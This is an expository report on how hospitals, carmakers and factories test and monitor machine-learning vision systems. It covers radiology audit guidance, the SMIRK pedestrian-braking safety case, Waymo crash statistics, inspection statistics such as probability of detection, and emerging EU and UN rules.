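In site acceptance testing, a hospital runs the product on its own images before anyone acts on the output. It can start with stored examinations whose outcomes it knows. Suppose a clinic that sees 50 cancers a year has five years of records, and the model finds 225 of the 250 cancers. The model's estimated sensitivity is 90%, with a 95% confidence interval of about 86% to 93%. This estimate is based on the clinic's own patients, unlike the figures from clearance, but some of the images may come from machines or software the clinic has since replaced.

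The hospital can then run a silent trial, also called shadow mode, on new cases. Three months would include about 2,000 examinations, enough to estimate a flag rate of 5% to within one percentage point, but only about 12 cancers, too few to estimate sensitivity precisely. A silent trial is therefore a good way to catch a badly set threshold. In London, two weeks of data were enough to show that Google's system was flagging too many women.

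The hospital also needs to check which patients the product is intended for. The Royal College of Radiologists' guidance for UK hospitals, *Post-deployment monitoring and safety reporting of AI medical imaging devices* (2026), describes a hypothetical emergency department that uses AI to move abnormal head scans up the reading list. A radiographer sees bleeding in a child's skull but assumes that the software will flag it. The product is not intended for children, so it does not prioritise the scan, and the child waits several hours. Afterwards, the department continues to use the software for adults but puts every child's head scan at the top of the list. The College cites a study in which suitability for children was unclear for 41% of devices.

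### The radiologists' monitoring guidance

The College sets out four steps for hospitals that already use AI: making an inventory of their AI products, deciding what to monitor, collecting the data and acting on any problem.

British law already requires an inventory of software that helps interpret images made with ionising radiation, such as X-rays and CT scans. The inventory must include the current version and the year it was installed. If staff also record the exact date of each update, they can check whether it coincides with a jump in alarms.

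For the second step, the College recommends monitoring whether staff use the product as intended, it processes all the right images on time, and it finds what it should. Staff then compare the product's output with pathology results or patient outcomes where they can, and otherwise with radiologists' reports. They also compare its results across scanners and image-processing software.

An example protocol for AI that detects collapsed lungs on chest X-rays describes two alternative audits. In the simpler one, staff review every X-ray that the AI flagged. This measures the share of alarms that are correct, but it cannot find collapsed lungs that the AI missed. In the fuller one, a program searches the radiologists' reports for the condition, and experts review each case where the AI and the report disagree. This also finds cases that the AI missed, unless the radiologist missed them too.

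The protocol also measures what the AI could add. While the AI runs in shadow mode, staff calculate its enhanced detection rate, which is the share of all confirmed cases that the AI flagged but the original report missed. If the AI alone caught 10 of 200 confirmed cases, the rate would be 5%.

The College suggests, as an example of a trigger, a targeted review if disagreement between the AI and radiologists rises from 3% to 8% over two audits. It leaves the sample size and the threshold for action to each hospital, and both choices matter. If the true rate is still 3%, an audit of 100 X-rays will show 8% or more about one time in 100. An audit of 50 will do so about one time in 16, so a hospital that audits several products would often investigate chance variation.

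### When the scanner or the software changes

The College gives two cases of updates that changed an AI product's results. Its account of the first, the Aberdeen upgrade, simplifies the original study. The College describes a clinical team that saw the recall rate of Mia, the AI product, triple to nearly 50% after the upgrade, then return to a level that met clinical expectations after recalibration. In the study, researchers ran Mia on stored images, and the recall rate near 50% came from using the vendor's original threshold. Even with a separate threshold for each software version, Mia recalled more than twice as many women as the first reader. A hospital that relied on the College's account would expect too much from recalibration.

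In the other case, the AI changed rather than the scanner. After an update to a program that measures lung nodules on CT scans, an internal audit compared the old and new versions on the same scans. The nodule counts differed in 80% of cases. In about 20% of patients, the measured size of a nodule changed enough to alter the follow-up. The audit did not establish which version was right, but it could be done without waiting for diagnoses.

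The same comparison can put an upper bound on how much the miss rate rises with a new version. The new version can miss a cancer only if the old one also missed it or the two versions disagree. If they agree on 300 past examinations with cancer, the new version's miss rate at that hospital is at most one percentage point above the old one's, at 95% confidence. This bound holds only for images like those in the comparison.

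A scanner upgrade is harder to test this way, because each patient has usually been examined only once. A service that has kept the raw detector readings could in principle process them with both versions of the X-ray software and compare the AI's scores.

### What the work buys

Local acceptance tests and comparisons between versions can therefore produce a numerical bound for a single hospital, which holds while the machines, patients and software stay the same. Clearance, change plans and the law cannot produce one without local data. The College's guidance does not produce one either, although a hospital that follows it will collect some of the cases needed for one.

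The College gives no figures for cost or workload. It recommends scaling monitoring to the risk of each use, so that audits do not cancel out the time the AI saves. It also notes that some NHS trusts lack the software to search reports automatically.

At the clinic with 8,000 examinations a year, letting software alone report the 60% it classes as normal would save roughly 9,600 readings a year, two for each examination. If a radiologist reread 100 of those examinations each month as an audit, that would use up an eighth of the saving. In the German programme, radiologists found one cancer in about 5,800 examinations that the software had classed as normal. At that rate, the audit would find about one missed cancer every five years, far too few to detect drift.

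Counting how many examinations the AI flags on each machine takes almost no effort and does not require waiting for diagnoses. These counts could have revealed the jump in Aberdeen within days. They could also have revealed the problem on the Philips machine in Switzerland, if staff had treated unusually few alarms as a warning.

A manufacturer can make this comparison more easily than a single hospital because it may have customers with every combination of scanner and software. The College suggests that hospitals ask suppliers whether they retest the product when new scanners or image-processing updates appear, and whether they collect and share incident reports from all their sites. Hospitals have the most leverage to insist on both before they sign a contract.

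## Assurance practice in transport

Safety engineers normally specify what a component must do in each situation, then check that it does. This doesn't work for a pedestrian detector, because no document can list every way a person might look to a camera. Engineers instead specify the conditions in which the car will drive, the data developers must train and test on, the error rates they will accept, and what the rest of the car does when the detector is wrong.

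### Standards for faults, limitations and attacks

A car may fail to brake for a pedestrian because its camera has broken, because low sun has blinded a working camera, or because someone has tampered with the scene. Different documents cover these causes:

- ISO 26262 covers faults, such as a loose camera cable or a programming mistake.
- ISO 21448 covers hazards that arise although every part works as designed. Engineers call this field SOTIF, for "safety of the intended functionality".
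- ISO/PAS 8800, published in 2024, adds guidance for AI components, including how to choose the data and how to argue that the remaining errors are acceptable.
- UL 4600, an American standard, sets out what a safety case for a self-driving vehicle should contain. A safety case is a structured argument, backed by evidence, that a system is acceptably safe for a stated use.
- UN Regulation 155 covers attacks. Countries that apply it approve a new type of car only if the maker has a system for managing cybersecurity. ISO/SAE 21434 describes the engineering work behind such a system.

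ISO 26262 comes closest to setting a failure rate. For the most dangerous hazards, it suggests a target of fewer than one random hardware failure per 100 million hours of operation. It has no equivalent figure for software, which does not wear out.

If a camera delivers a sharp picture of thick fog to an undamaged network, neither has a fault in this sense, so ISO 21448 applies. The standard sorts driving scenarios by whether the developers know about them and whether they lead to dangerous behaviour. The examples here are for a pedestrian detector.

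| | Harmless | Hazardous |
|---|---|---|
| Known | A person crossing at noon, whom the detector finds in tests | Low sun, in which tests have shown that the detector misses people |
| Unknown | An odd costume that nobody has tested but the detector would handle | A person carrying a mattress, whom the detector would miss but nobody has thought to test |

*Ergo, SMIRK is Safe* (Borg, Henriksson and colleagues, 2022) describes how developers handle hazardous scenarios. They test the known ones and change the system if the risk is too high. They then search for unknown ones, add any they find to the known list, and estimate how likely the car is to meet any that remain unknown.

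Test data limit that last estimate. If a test fleet drives 300,000 miles without encountering a new hazard, the zero-failure upper bound on the rate of new hazards is one per 100,000 miles, and it holds only for similar roads and weather. Each carmaker has to make its own case that its evidence is sufficient.

### A published safety case

Carmakers rarely publish their safety cases. Borg and colleagues, from Swedish research institutes and engineering firms, built a pedestrian emergency braking system called SMIRK partly to publish its safety case. SMIRK runs only in a driving simulator. The team followed AMLAS, a method from the University of York that calls for 34 pieces of evidence, including safety requirements and a log of known errors.

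SMIRK's operational design domain, the conditions in which the system is meant to work, is deliberately narrow. It covers single-lane country roads at speeds up to 70 km/h, in clear daylight with the sun overhead. It allows no other traffic and at most one pedestrian, who stands still or moves in a straight line at a constant speed below 15 km/h. The requirements exclude pedestrians who are sitting or lying on the road.

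SMIRK decides whether to brake in four steps:

1. Radar detects an object that the car will hit within four seconds.
2. A neural network looks for a pedestrian in the latest camera image.
3. If it finds one, an out-of-distribution monitor checks whether the object resembles the training data.
4. Simple rules reject impossible results, such as a flying pedestrian, and the car brakes if nothing has vetoed the detection.

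The team identified two hazards. Missing a pedestrian is the more severe, but the driver can still brake. Braking for something that is not a pedestrian can also kill, and the driver cannot counteract it. The team therefore added a monitor that prevents unnecessary braking, even if the system then misses some pedestrians. This reasoning would not apply to a car without a driver.

The data requirements follow from the operational design domain. The images must show pedestrians at every distance from 10 to 100 metres, from all angles, and at every speed up to a run. The box marking each pedestrian may be at most 10% larger than necessary. The team compared the mix of men, women and children with Swedish accident statistics.

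The simulator supplied eight human figures and five simple shapes, such as cones and cubes, as unfamiliar objects. Developers trained the network on three of the human figures. Engineers from another company then tested it on three others: a woman in business clothes, a child and a male construction worker. The test set had 208,884 images, but they came from fewer than 2,000 simulated scenarios and showed only three people, so there were far fewer independent cases than images.

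### What the monitor caught and what it cost

SMIRK's monitor is an autoencoder, a network that compresses an image and rebuilds it. Because it was trained on pictures of pedestrians, it should rebuild other objects less accurately. If the average squared error exceeds a threshold, SMIRK rejects the object as unfamiliar and does not brake. After a single rejection, SMIRK ignores that object from then on.

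The table gives the results on the independent test images. The percentages in the first three rows are shares of all images in the stated range, including a few without a pedestrian.

| | Limit | Detector alone | With monitor |
|---|---|---|---|
| Correct detections within 80 m | at least 93% | 96.1% | 94.4% |
| Missed pedestrians within 50 m | at most 7% | 0.18% | 3.2% |
| False positives within 80 m | at most 0.1% | 0.21% | 0.015% |
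| Runs of five images with two or more misses, within 80 m | at most 3% | 0.13% | 2.3% |

The detector raised too many false positives on its own. Adding the monitor cut them from 330 to 23 but increased misses within 50 metres from 165 to 2,927. Borg and colleagues conclude that SMIRK meets all its requirements.

A mismatch between the requirement and the test weakens that conclusion. The written requirement allows two or more misses in at most 1% of five-image runs, but the test used a limit of 3%. SMIRK with its monitor had two or more misses in 2.3% of runs, so it passes the test but fails the requirement as written.

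Of the 2,762 misses that the monitor added, all within 50 metres, 2,546 were on images of the construction worker. He appears in roughly 30,700 images at that range, so SMIRK missed him in at least 8% of them. This exceeds the 7% limit, although the average over the three pedestrian figures does not show it. SMIRK is also required to recognise pedestrians whatever they look like. The figures in the training data wore casual or business clothes, so the monitor may have treated work clothes as a sign that the object was not a person.

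The monitor is also poorly suited to detecting when the car has left its operational design domain. An early version examined the whole image and showed promise at recognising nightfall and heavy fog, but it could not reliably reject the simple shapes. The final version examines only the detected object. It runs only after the detector has reported a pedestrian, so it can cancel braking but not start it, and it would not examine a pedestrian the detector had missed in fog. A road-going car would need a separate check on visibility, the function at issue in the Tesla investigation.

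In complete simulated drives, SMIRK braked in all 25 pedestrian scenarios and did not brake for the shapes in the other 13, but it still hit the pedestrian twice. In one collision, a person 20 metres away ran towards a car travelling at 16 metres a second, and the car had barely slowed before impact. Repeating the scenarios with small random changes revealed no further problems. The team chose the 25 pedestrian scenarios to cover combinations of conditions, not as a random sample of real encounters, so the results don't strictly bound how often SMIRK would fail to brake in real encounters. Even with a random sample of that size, braking every time would show only that it fails to brake in at most 11% of encounters.

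Borg and colleagues acknowledge several gaps. Apart from moving clouds, the simulated scenery hardly varied, so the detector encountered few of the objects it might mistake for people on a real road. Every pedestrian had the same radar signature. The monitor was unreliable within 10 metres, so the team switched it off there. The detector also did worse on people partly outside the picture, missing 16% of them on its own and 22% with the monitor.

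The safety case leaves out attacks because ISO 21448 excludes them. It also leaves out real weather and traffic, yet it still needed 34 pieces of evidence. Every time the operational design domain was widened, new data and tests would be required.

### Two cameras in the same fog

Engineers often add a second component so that a car remains safe if one fails. Suppose a camera-based detector misses one pedestrian in 1,000. If a second detector has the same miss rate and fails independently, both will miss only one pedestrian in a million.

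Fog and glare break the assumption of independence because they can blind both cameras together. Let p be the miss rate of one camera and β the share of its misses whose cause also disables the other. Then

P(both miss) = βp + ((1 − β)p)²

The first term is the rate of shared failures and the second is the rate of coincidences. The table shows how many pedestrians in a million all the cameras would miss, compared with 1,000 for a single camera.

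| Share of misses with a common cause | Two cameras | Three cameras |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 | 0.001 |
| 1% | 11 | 10 |
| 10% | 101 | 100 |
| 50% | 500 | 500 |

If fog and glare cause half of one camera's misses, adding a second camera only halves the miss rate, and a third adds almost no benefit. A less accurate sensor that fails for different reasons can do much better. A radar that missed 5% of pedestrians whatever the visibility would reduce 1,000 camera misses to 50, provided that the car braked when either sensor detected a pedestrian. The car would then also brake for false alarms from either sensor.

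SMIRK has a radar and a camera but brakes only when both indicate a pedestrian, so the second sensor provides redundancy against unnecessary braking but not against misses. With the same miss rates, it would miss 5.1% of pedestrians, more than either sensor alone.

ISO 26262 lets engineers divide a strict requirement between two components only if they show that the components are sufficiently independent. Suppose the components are two cameras that detect pedestrians. To establish by testing that at most 1% of misses have a common cause, engineers would need to observe about 300 misses by one camera without the other missing the same pedestrian. If the first camera misses one pedestrian in 1,000, the test would need about 300,000 pedestrians, in a representative mix of weather.

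Shared training data, like weather, can cause redundant vision systems to fail together. Two networks trained on the same images may both fail on an unusual pedestrian in perfect visibility, and a second camera feeding the same network adds even less protection.

### Waymo's crash record

Evidence about complete self-driving systems now comes from ordinary traffic. Waymo (2026), which runs driverless taxis in the United States, compared its crashes with those of human drivers. Its cars had driven 220.6 million miles with no one at the wheel by the end of March 2026, in Phoenix, the San Francisco Bay Area, Los Angeles, Austin and Atlanta.

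The table compares Waymo's crash count with the number expected if average human drivers had covered the same distance in the same areas. Some counts are approximate because Waymo publishes rounded rates. The 95% intervals are calculated from Waymo's crash counts using the exact Poisson method, which suits rare events, and treat the human rate as known.

| Crashes involving | Expected from human drivers | Waymo | Reduction | 95% interval |
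|---|---|---|---|---|
| A serious injury or death | 50 | 3 | 94% | 83% to 99% |
| An airbag deployment | 371 | 66 | 82% | 77% to 86% |
| Any reported injury | 863 | 156 | 82% | 79% to 85% |
| An injured pedestrian | 81 | 6 | 93% | 84% to 97% |
| An injured cyclist | 56 | 9 | 84% | 69% to 93% |

Chance therefore does not plausibly explain the overall difference. An earlier paper, *Comparison of Waymo Rider-Only Crash Rates by Crash Type to Human Benchmarks*, covered 56.7 million miles and reported a 96% reduction in injury crashes between vehicles at intersections, with an interval of 87% to 99%.

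The bigger uncertainty is whether the comparison is fair, which these intervals do not measure. *When Compliance Data Masquerades as Evaluation* (2026) argues that counting miles does not settle whether it is fair, because the result depends on how researchers build the human benchmark and on the location, driving conditions and operational design domain. Waymo adjusts for where in each city its cars drive and excludes freeways, but lacks the data to match the time of day. The cities where it operates also have little snow.

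Another adjustment assumes that people fail to report 32% of injury crashes to the police. Without it, the reduction in injury crashes would still be about 73%, rather than 82%. The benchmark includes drunk and distracted drivers and older cars, so the data do not show that Waymo is safer than an attentive driver in a new car.

Insurance data address part of this objection. *Credibility-Weighted Pricing of Autonomous Vehicle Liability Under Operational Design Domain Shift* (2026) describes a study of liability claims over 25.3 million Waymo miles. Bodily injury claims were 92% lower than for the general driving population and 90% lower than for recent cars with driver assistance. The insurer Swiss Re carried out the study with Waymo, so it isn't fully independent.

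*Where ADS Crashes Differ* (2026) avoids the need for mileage data by comparing the mix of crash types across all US operators of driverless cars. It finds a pattern consistent with Waymo's large reductions in intersection and single-vehicle crashes. This method cannot show whether the overall crash rate per mile is high or low.

Some types of crash are still too rare to compare Waymo's rate reliably with that of human drivers. Waymo reports deaths together with serious injuries, and it would need 275 million miles without a death to show that its fatality rate is no worse than the American average. Its mileage falls short of that. In Atlanta, Waymo reports a 100% reduction in serious-injury crashes, but human drivers would have had only about 1.2 such crashes over the same distance. A fleet with the same crash rate as human drivers would have about a 29% chance of having none.

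The results for some crash types are also uncertain. Waymo's cars were in 8 head-on crashes with an airbag deployment, compared with 11 expected, but the interval runs from 69% fewer to 43% more crashes than expected.

None of these figures measures the error rate of a vision model. Waymo's cars also use lidar, radar and detailed maps, and the company changed its software while the cars were driving those miles. The record is good evidence of how the whole system performs on those streets, but not of how it would perform after a distribution shift such as a move to snowy cities.

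### New rules for cars and aircraft

On 24 June 2026 a UN forum adopted the first global rules for fully automated driving. According to The Korea Herald's *First global rules adopted for self-driving cars*, the forum approved identical requirements in two votes, under separate international agreements. Countries in the 1958 agreement recognise each other's approvals, so a manufacturer whose car is approved in one country can sell it in the others without further checks. The United States, Canada and China belong only to the 1998 agreement, which has no mutual recognition.

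The rules are not yet in force, but a UN official expected them to take effect in January 2027. On 30 July the United Nations (2026) formally notified governments of the regulation under the 1958 agreement, and a country can still object or decline to apply it. Bennett Jones, in *First Global Regulatory Framework For Autonomous Vehicles* (2026), expects Canada to update its own vehicle standards in the coming years.

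According to GlobalAutoRegs' *ADS* (2026), manufacturers will have to run a safety management system, test their cars in simulation and on tracks and roads, write a safety case, and monitor the cars after sale. They must show that the car poses "no unreasonable risk". Sidley's *A New Global Milestone for Autonomous Vehicles* (2026) notes that the draft set no single performance figure that every car had to meet.

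This makes sense for systems with very different operational design domains, but it leaves the manufacturer to argue for an acceptable failure rate and the authority to judge it. Mutual recognition also extends an approval to countries where the supporting evidence may not apply, because a detector's miss rate measured in one country may not hold in another with different roads, signs and weather. FIA's *First UN Global Regulations on Automated Driving Systems Adopted*, a statement from the international motoring federation, calls the rules a beginning and not a "definitive validation" of the technology.

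Aviation is further from final rules. In November 2025, the European Union Aviation Safety Agency (EASA) proposed detailed specifications for trustworthy AI in response to the EU AI Act. They cover AI that assists people or works alongside them, including systems based on supervised and unsupervised learning, according to Aviación al Día's *EASA publishes its first regulatory proposal on artificial intelligence in aviation* (2025). Bailey (2025), in *EASA opens first artificial intelligence consultation*, reports that a second proposal, due in 2026, would apply this general framework to particular areas of aviation. EASA (2026) still described the framework as a proposal in a paper for a September 2026 conference.

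EASA's approach includes an operational design domain for the machine-learning component itself. For a camera system that finds the runway, engineers might specify the range of distances, sun angles and runway markings it has to handle. The agency expects its rules to maintain the current level of safety, but testing alone cannot show that a vision model meets that level for the most critical aircraft systems. Such a model would therefore need an independent safeguard, or have to be limited to tasks where its errors could not be catastrophic.

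### When an attack looks like bad weather

Snow on a stop sign can keep a car from detecting it, and so can a sticker designed for that purpose. Companies cover the snow in their safety analysis under ISO 21448 and the sticker in their security analysis under ISO/SAE 21434. ISO 26262 calls for contact between the safety and cybersecurity teams, but contact alone does not produce a joint estimate of how often the car will fail to detect the sign.

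The two analyses also measure likelihood differently. Safety engineers estimate how often snow covers signs, while security engineers estimate how much time, skill, equipment and access an attacker would need. A security rating of "difficult" can't be added to a rate of one in 10,000 signs, and the security rating can become outdated as soon as someone publishes a working attack pattern.

A common list of failures would at least let both teams check each safeguard against both kinds of cause:

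| Safeguard | Fog, snow or glare | A pattern designed to fool the camera |
|---|---|---|
| Second camera with a similar network | Little help if both lose the view | Little help if both networks use the same fragile features |
| Radar | Can still detect a pedestrian | Can still detect a pedestrian, but cannot read a sign |
| Map of stop signs | Supplies a sign the camera missed | Supplies a hidden sign and casts doubt on a false one |
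| Out-of-distribution monitor | Can help if it examines the whole scene | Weak against an attacker who knows how it works |
| Adversarial training | Can lower accuracy in fog | Helps against changes like those used in training |

In traffic-sign tests on commercial cars, most attempts to hide a sign failed, which suggests that some existing safeguards already work against both attacks and natural changes in conditions. But adversarial training, a defence against attacks, can weaken the safety case by making a model less accurate in fog. If a carmaker's security team uses it to retrain a pedestrian detector, the safety team has to repeat its bad-weather tests before it can use the old miss rate as evidence.

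Borg and colleagues recommend engineering safety and security together and plan to use SMIRK to study adversarial attacks. SMIRK's monitor would be a natural target, because an attacker who made a pedestrian look unfamiliar in a single image could stop SMIRK from braking for that person, even if the detector recognised the pedestrian in every image.

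## Assurance practice in manufacturing

Factories use vision models to inspect products and to protect people near machines. Inspection errors send bad parts to customers or good parts to scrap. An error in a protection system can injure a worker within a second. Quality engineers treat an inspection camera as a measuring instrument and check it against parts whose condition they know. Machine-safety engineers measure dangerous failures per hour, but this metric was designed for hardware and is poorly suited to learned detectors.

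### Fixing the light and the camera

A factory can prevent much of the shift in its inspection images, whereas a carmaker can't control the weather its vehicles drive in. Engineers enclose the inspection station to keep out daylight, regulate the current to the lamps, bolt down the camera, and lock its focus and exposure. Benchmarks such as MVTec AD 2 test whether a model tolerates changes in lighting, but that tolerance matters less if the lighting rarely changes.

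Lamps age and lenses collect dust. A white tile in the corner of every picture helps reveal this. If the tile normally reads 200 on the 0–255 scale and now reads 180, software can multiply every pixel value by 200/180, or 1.11. This correction doesn't work if a lamp has moved, because the tile may look the same while a scratch no longer casts a shadow.

Controlled lighting also does not protect a model against changes in the parts or in the acceptance criteria. A new supplier's castings may have a rougher surface, a worn tool may leave a new kind of mark, and a customer may tighten the limit on scratches.

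### Escapes and false rejects

The escape rate is the share of accepted parts that are defective, and the false-reject rate is the share of good parts that the camera rejects. On the line that makes 10,000 parts a day, the model misses one of the 10 defective parts, so the escape rate is about 100 per million accepted parts.

If a worn tool raises the number of defective parts to 100 a day, the escape rate rises to about 1,000 per million even though the model is as good as before. A customer who receives more bad parts therefore can't tell whether the camera or the production process has got worse. Engineers have to measure the camera's sensitivity separately, using known defective parts.

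### Repeatability and reproducibility

A repeatability and reproducibility study measures how much an instrument's readings vary when the part stays the same. Repeatability is the variation when one station measures one part several times. Reproducibility is the variation when something else changes, such as the station or the person loading the part. If σ stands for a standard deviation, the two combine as

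σ²(measurement) = σ²(repeatability) + σ²(reproducibility)

Suppose a model measures scratch length with a repeatability of 0.02 mm and a reproducibility of 0.03 mm. The combined standard deviation is 0.036 mm. If the limit is 0.3 mm and the errors are normally distributed, a 0.35 mm scratch has about an 8% chance of passing.

A fixed network normally gives the same answer every time it receives the same file, so running stored pictures twice would make the instrument look perfectly repeatable. In use, its results vary because of vibration, sensor noise and the way the part sits under the lamp. To measure this variation, engineers have to take the part out, put it back and photograph it again.

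When the model gives only a pass or a fail, manufacturers run a mixed set of good and bad parts through it several times and count how often its answer for the same part changes. This measures repeatability rather than accuracy, since a model that misses the same crack on every run is still perfectly repeatable.

### Reference parts run at set intervals

A factory can detect drift by running the same good and defective reference parts past the camera at the start of every shift. Recording the parts' scores is better than recording only whether they pass. On the line that rejects anything above 14.7, dust on the lens that lowered every score by 0.5 would cut sensitivity from 90% to 85%. With ten defective reference parts, on average only half a part would change from reject to pass, so staff might well notice no difference. But if each part's score normally varies by 0.5 from run to run, the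 average of ten varies by only 0.16, so a drop of 0.5 in that average would be clear.

Regular checks also limit the number of parts affected by an undetected failure. If the reference parts pass at 6 a.m. and fail at 2 p.m., the factory can hold back the roughly 3,300 parts made in between and inspect them again, whereas a self-driving car cannot correct a detection error after a collision.

Reference parts test the lamp, camera and model on known defects. They do not show whether the model would detect a new kind of defect or work on another supplier's material. Handling also scratches the parts over the years, so their scores can drift.

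### Why sampling the output finds so little

In acceptance sampling, inspectors check n parts from a batch and accept the batch if they find no more than c defective ones. With n = 300 and c = 0, a batch in which 1% of parts are defective has about a 5% chance of being accepted.

The same plan is a poor check on a camera when defects are rare. At an escape rate of 100 per million, a sample of 300 accepted parts would contain an escape about 3% of the time. If the camera stopped rejecting parts, one in 1,000 accepted parts would be defective, and the sample would still contain no defective parts about 74% of the time. Running a few known defective parts through the camera would reveal that failure at once.

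### Probability of detection and the 29-of-29 rule

Non-destructive testing looks for flaws without damaging the part, for example with ultrasound or X-rays. Engineers in this field describe an inspection by its probability of detection (POD), the chance of finding a flaw of size a. The US Department of Defense's handbook MIL-HDBK-1823A explains how to estimate the curve from tests on parts with known flaws. For inspections that end in a yes or a no, a common model is

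ln[POD / (1 − POD)] = b₀ + b₁ ln(a)

With a in millimetres, b₀ = 8.05 and b₁ = 5, the inspection finds 19% of flaws 0.15 mm long, 50% at 0.2 mm, 90% at 0.31 mm and 99% at 0.5 mm. The size at which the curve reaches 90% is called a90. Because engineers fit the curve to a limited number of flaws, they usually quote a larger size, a90/95, at which the lower 95% confidence limit reaches 90%.

Aircraft engineers use the size of the largest crack an inspection might miss, not the smallest it can find, to decide how often to inspect. They assume that a crack this large is already present, calculate how long it would take to grow to a dangerous length, and schedule further inspections within that time.

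A simpler test applies the zero-failure bound to flaws of a single size. If the true POD is below 90%, the chance of 29 detections in 29 trials is less than

0.9²⁹ ≈ 0.047

If an inspection's probability of detection (POD) were 90%, its chance of finding all the flaws in a test with 29 flaws would be 0.047. This is below 5%, so finding all 29 shows a POD of at least 90% with 95% confidence. With 28 flaws, the chance would be 0.052, which is just too high. An inspection that misses one flaw can still meet the same standard, but the test needs 46 flaws.

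Good systems often fail the test. One that finds 95% of such flaws passes only 23% of the time, which tempts engineers to repeat it. If they allow five attempts, a system with a POD of exactly 90% has a 21% chance of passing at least once, so the claim of 95% confidence is no longer true.

A POD of 90% also means that one flaw in ten can be missed. This may be acceptable for an aircraft part that engineers will inspect several times while a crack is small, but a brake disc usually passes the camera only once. To show a POD of 99% in the same way, the factory would need 299 flawed discs.

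### Planted defects

Factories rarely have 29 real flaws of the right size, let alone 299, so they make artificial ones. A machinist can cut a notch 0.3 mm long, but it tends to be straight, open and clean. A fatigue crack of the same length may be crooked, nearly closed and full of oil, and much harder to see.

If developers both train and test a learned detector on notches, the network may learn to recognise marks left by the cutting tool, which predict the right answer throughout the test but are absent from real cracks. POD curves also assume that larger flaws are easier to find, but a network might detect small cracks like those in its training data and miss a larger one with an unusual shape.

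Planted flaws can also inflate measured sensitivity if they are too obvious, just as a hospital study of severely ill patients can, because clear cases are easier to detect. A factory can reduce this bias by keeping every defective part that a later test or a customer finds and adding it to the test set. The model is known to miss these parts, so engineers should report the results for them separately instead of including them in the average.

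### Injectable medicines

European rules require manufacturers to inspect every filled container of an injectable medicine. For decades, trained people have done this by holding vials against black and white backgrounds and looking for particles. A method named after Julius Knapp compares a machine with them:

1. Several inspectors examine the same few hundred vials many times without knowing their earlier answers.
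2. The manufacturer calculates how often they rejected each vial. Vials rejected at least 70% of the time form the "reject zone".
3. The machine inspects the same vials repeatedly. Its average rejection rate in the reject zone must be at least as high as the inspectors' rate.

The average can hide poor performance on one kind of defect. Suppose the zone has 30 vials with glass particles and 10 with fibres, and people reject 86% of each kind. A model that rejects 99% of the vials with glass and 60% of those with fibres averages 89%, so it passes. The zone also leaves out defects that people usually miss, so the test does not measure how well the model finds them.

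The European Commission is developing EU rules on AI in medicine production with PIC/S, a network of medicines inspectorates, as an annex to the guidelines on good manufacturing practice. PIC/S's draft *Annex 22* would require a model to perform at least as well as the process it replaces, so the manufacturer would have to know how well that process works. Acceptance criteria could differ between subgroups, such as types of defect, and each subgroup would need enough test cases for adequate statistical confidence.

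If people reject 86% of vials with a given defect and the model rejects 90%, a manufacturer would need to test more than 200 vials with that defect to show with 95% confidence that the model is no worse than people. The draft discourages using generative AI to create test data, and vials used in training generally must not be used in the final test.

For uses that directly affect patient safety, product quality or data integrity, the draft permits only models that are both static, meaning they do not learn in use, and deterministic, meaning they give identical outputs for identical inputs. Static models avoid the hazards of adaptation during use. A deterministic model can still give different outputs for the same vial, because two photographs of it are never quite identical. The determinism requirement would exclude randomized smoothing, the certified defence based on noisy copies, unless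 the software used the same noise every time.

The draft requires manufacturers to monitor the model's performance regularly to detect changes in the system (PIC/S give the example of deteriorating light). Manufacturers must also check whether the images still fall within the intended range, using drift metrics they have defined. The draft sets no threshold or interval for either check, but it goes further on prevention than the rules for hospitals. Any change to the process, including the physical objects the camera photographs, requires manufacturers to assess whether to retest the model, so a new glass supplier would trigger a review before any drift appeared in the data.

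The annex is still a draft, and its exclusion of adaptive and probabilistic models, the part most relevant to vision models, could change. The European Commission's *Stakeholders’ Consultation on EudraLex Volume 4* has closed, and European Pharmaceutical Review expected a final version in 2026 but warned that the date might move. GMP Publishing's *European GMP Regulations* reports that many respondents wanted risk-based rules instead of a ban on particular technologies. GMP Publishing's *Annex 22* reports that the European Medicines Agency was reassessing the exclusion and had scheduled a workshop on the annex for 30 June and 1 July 2026.

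### Performance levels for machine safety

A robot arm can crush someone who walks into its working area. If a fence is impractical, a protective device has to detect the person and stop the arm. ISO 13849-1 grades such safety functions by their average rate of dangerous failures, meaning failures that would leave the machine running when it should stop.

| Performance level | Dangerous failures per hour | Average time between failures, at least |
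|---|---|---|
| a | 10⁻⁵ to 10⁻⁴ | 1 year |
| b | 3 × 10⁻⁶ to 10⁻⁵ | 11 years |
| c | 10⁻⁶ to 3 × 10⁻⁶ | 38 years |
| d | 10⁻⁷ to 10⁻⁶ | 114 years |
| e | 10⁻⁸ to 10⁻⁷ | 1,140 years |

The times assume the device runs continuously. Engineers choose the level from the severity of the possible injury, how often people are exposed and whether they could get out of the way. They then calculate the failure rate from the reliability of the components, the amount of duplication and the share of its own faults the device detects. Standards for industrial robots have long used level d for many functions. A company with 1,000 devices at the maximum failure rate for that level could still expect about nine dangerous failures a year.

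These figures cover hardware failures, but not cases where a working device fails to detect a person. The IEC 61496 series covers detection by light curtains, laser scanners and vision-based protective devices. Its technical specifications for cameras deal with two designs. One monitors a known pattern and stops the machine when something covers it. The other uses two cameras to measure distance and stops the machine when anything enters the danger zone. In tests, engineers place objects of specified size and appearance in the zone and check that the device responds.

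Neither design has to recognise people, because any unfamiliar object stops the machine. With a learned person detector, the machine stops only if the network recognises someone. It might therefore not stop for a worker crouching under a tarpaulin, who would trigger either of the other designs. The standard test objects are also of little use for testing a learned detector, since a network that finds people should ignore a cylinder.

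The factory also cannot easily show by testing that the miss rate is low enough. Suppose a person enters the danger zone once an hour and engineers want missed people to cause fewer than one dangerous failure in a million hours, the upper limit for level d. By the zero-failure bound, they would need three million entries without a miss, which would take about 340 years at one site. A thousand sites could record that many entries in four months, but the test would be sufficient only if their workers, clothing and lighting were representative of every later site.

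A learned detector is easier to justify as an addition to a conventional device. If a laser scanner always stops the robot at close range, the detector can slow the robot earlier when someone approaches. If the detector misses the person, the robot stops abruptly instead of injuring them. This benefit disappears if the detector can also override the scanner's stop, because it might classify a person as a pallet.

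### The EU Machinery Regulation

The EU's Machinery Regulation replaces an older directive on 20 January 2027, according to IBF Solutions' *Amendments for the new Machinery Regulation (EU) 2023/1230*. The text published by the Council of the EU requires protective devices to prevent people from reaching moving parts, and the failure of a component must stop those parts or prevent them from starting. The regulation gives no acceptable failure rate for this protection. The rule on failed components gives little protection against a vision network that misses a person even though every component works.

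Most machine manufacturers assess their own products. The European Parliament's summary of the regulation lists six categories that need an outside assessor, including safety components with "self-evolving behaviour" based on machine learning. According to the Council of the EU text, these components are included because they are opaque, autonomous, connected and dependent on data. The text exempts software that cannot learn or evolve and only carries out programmed functions.

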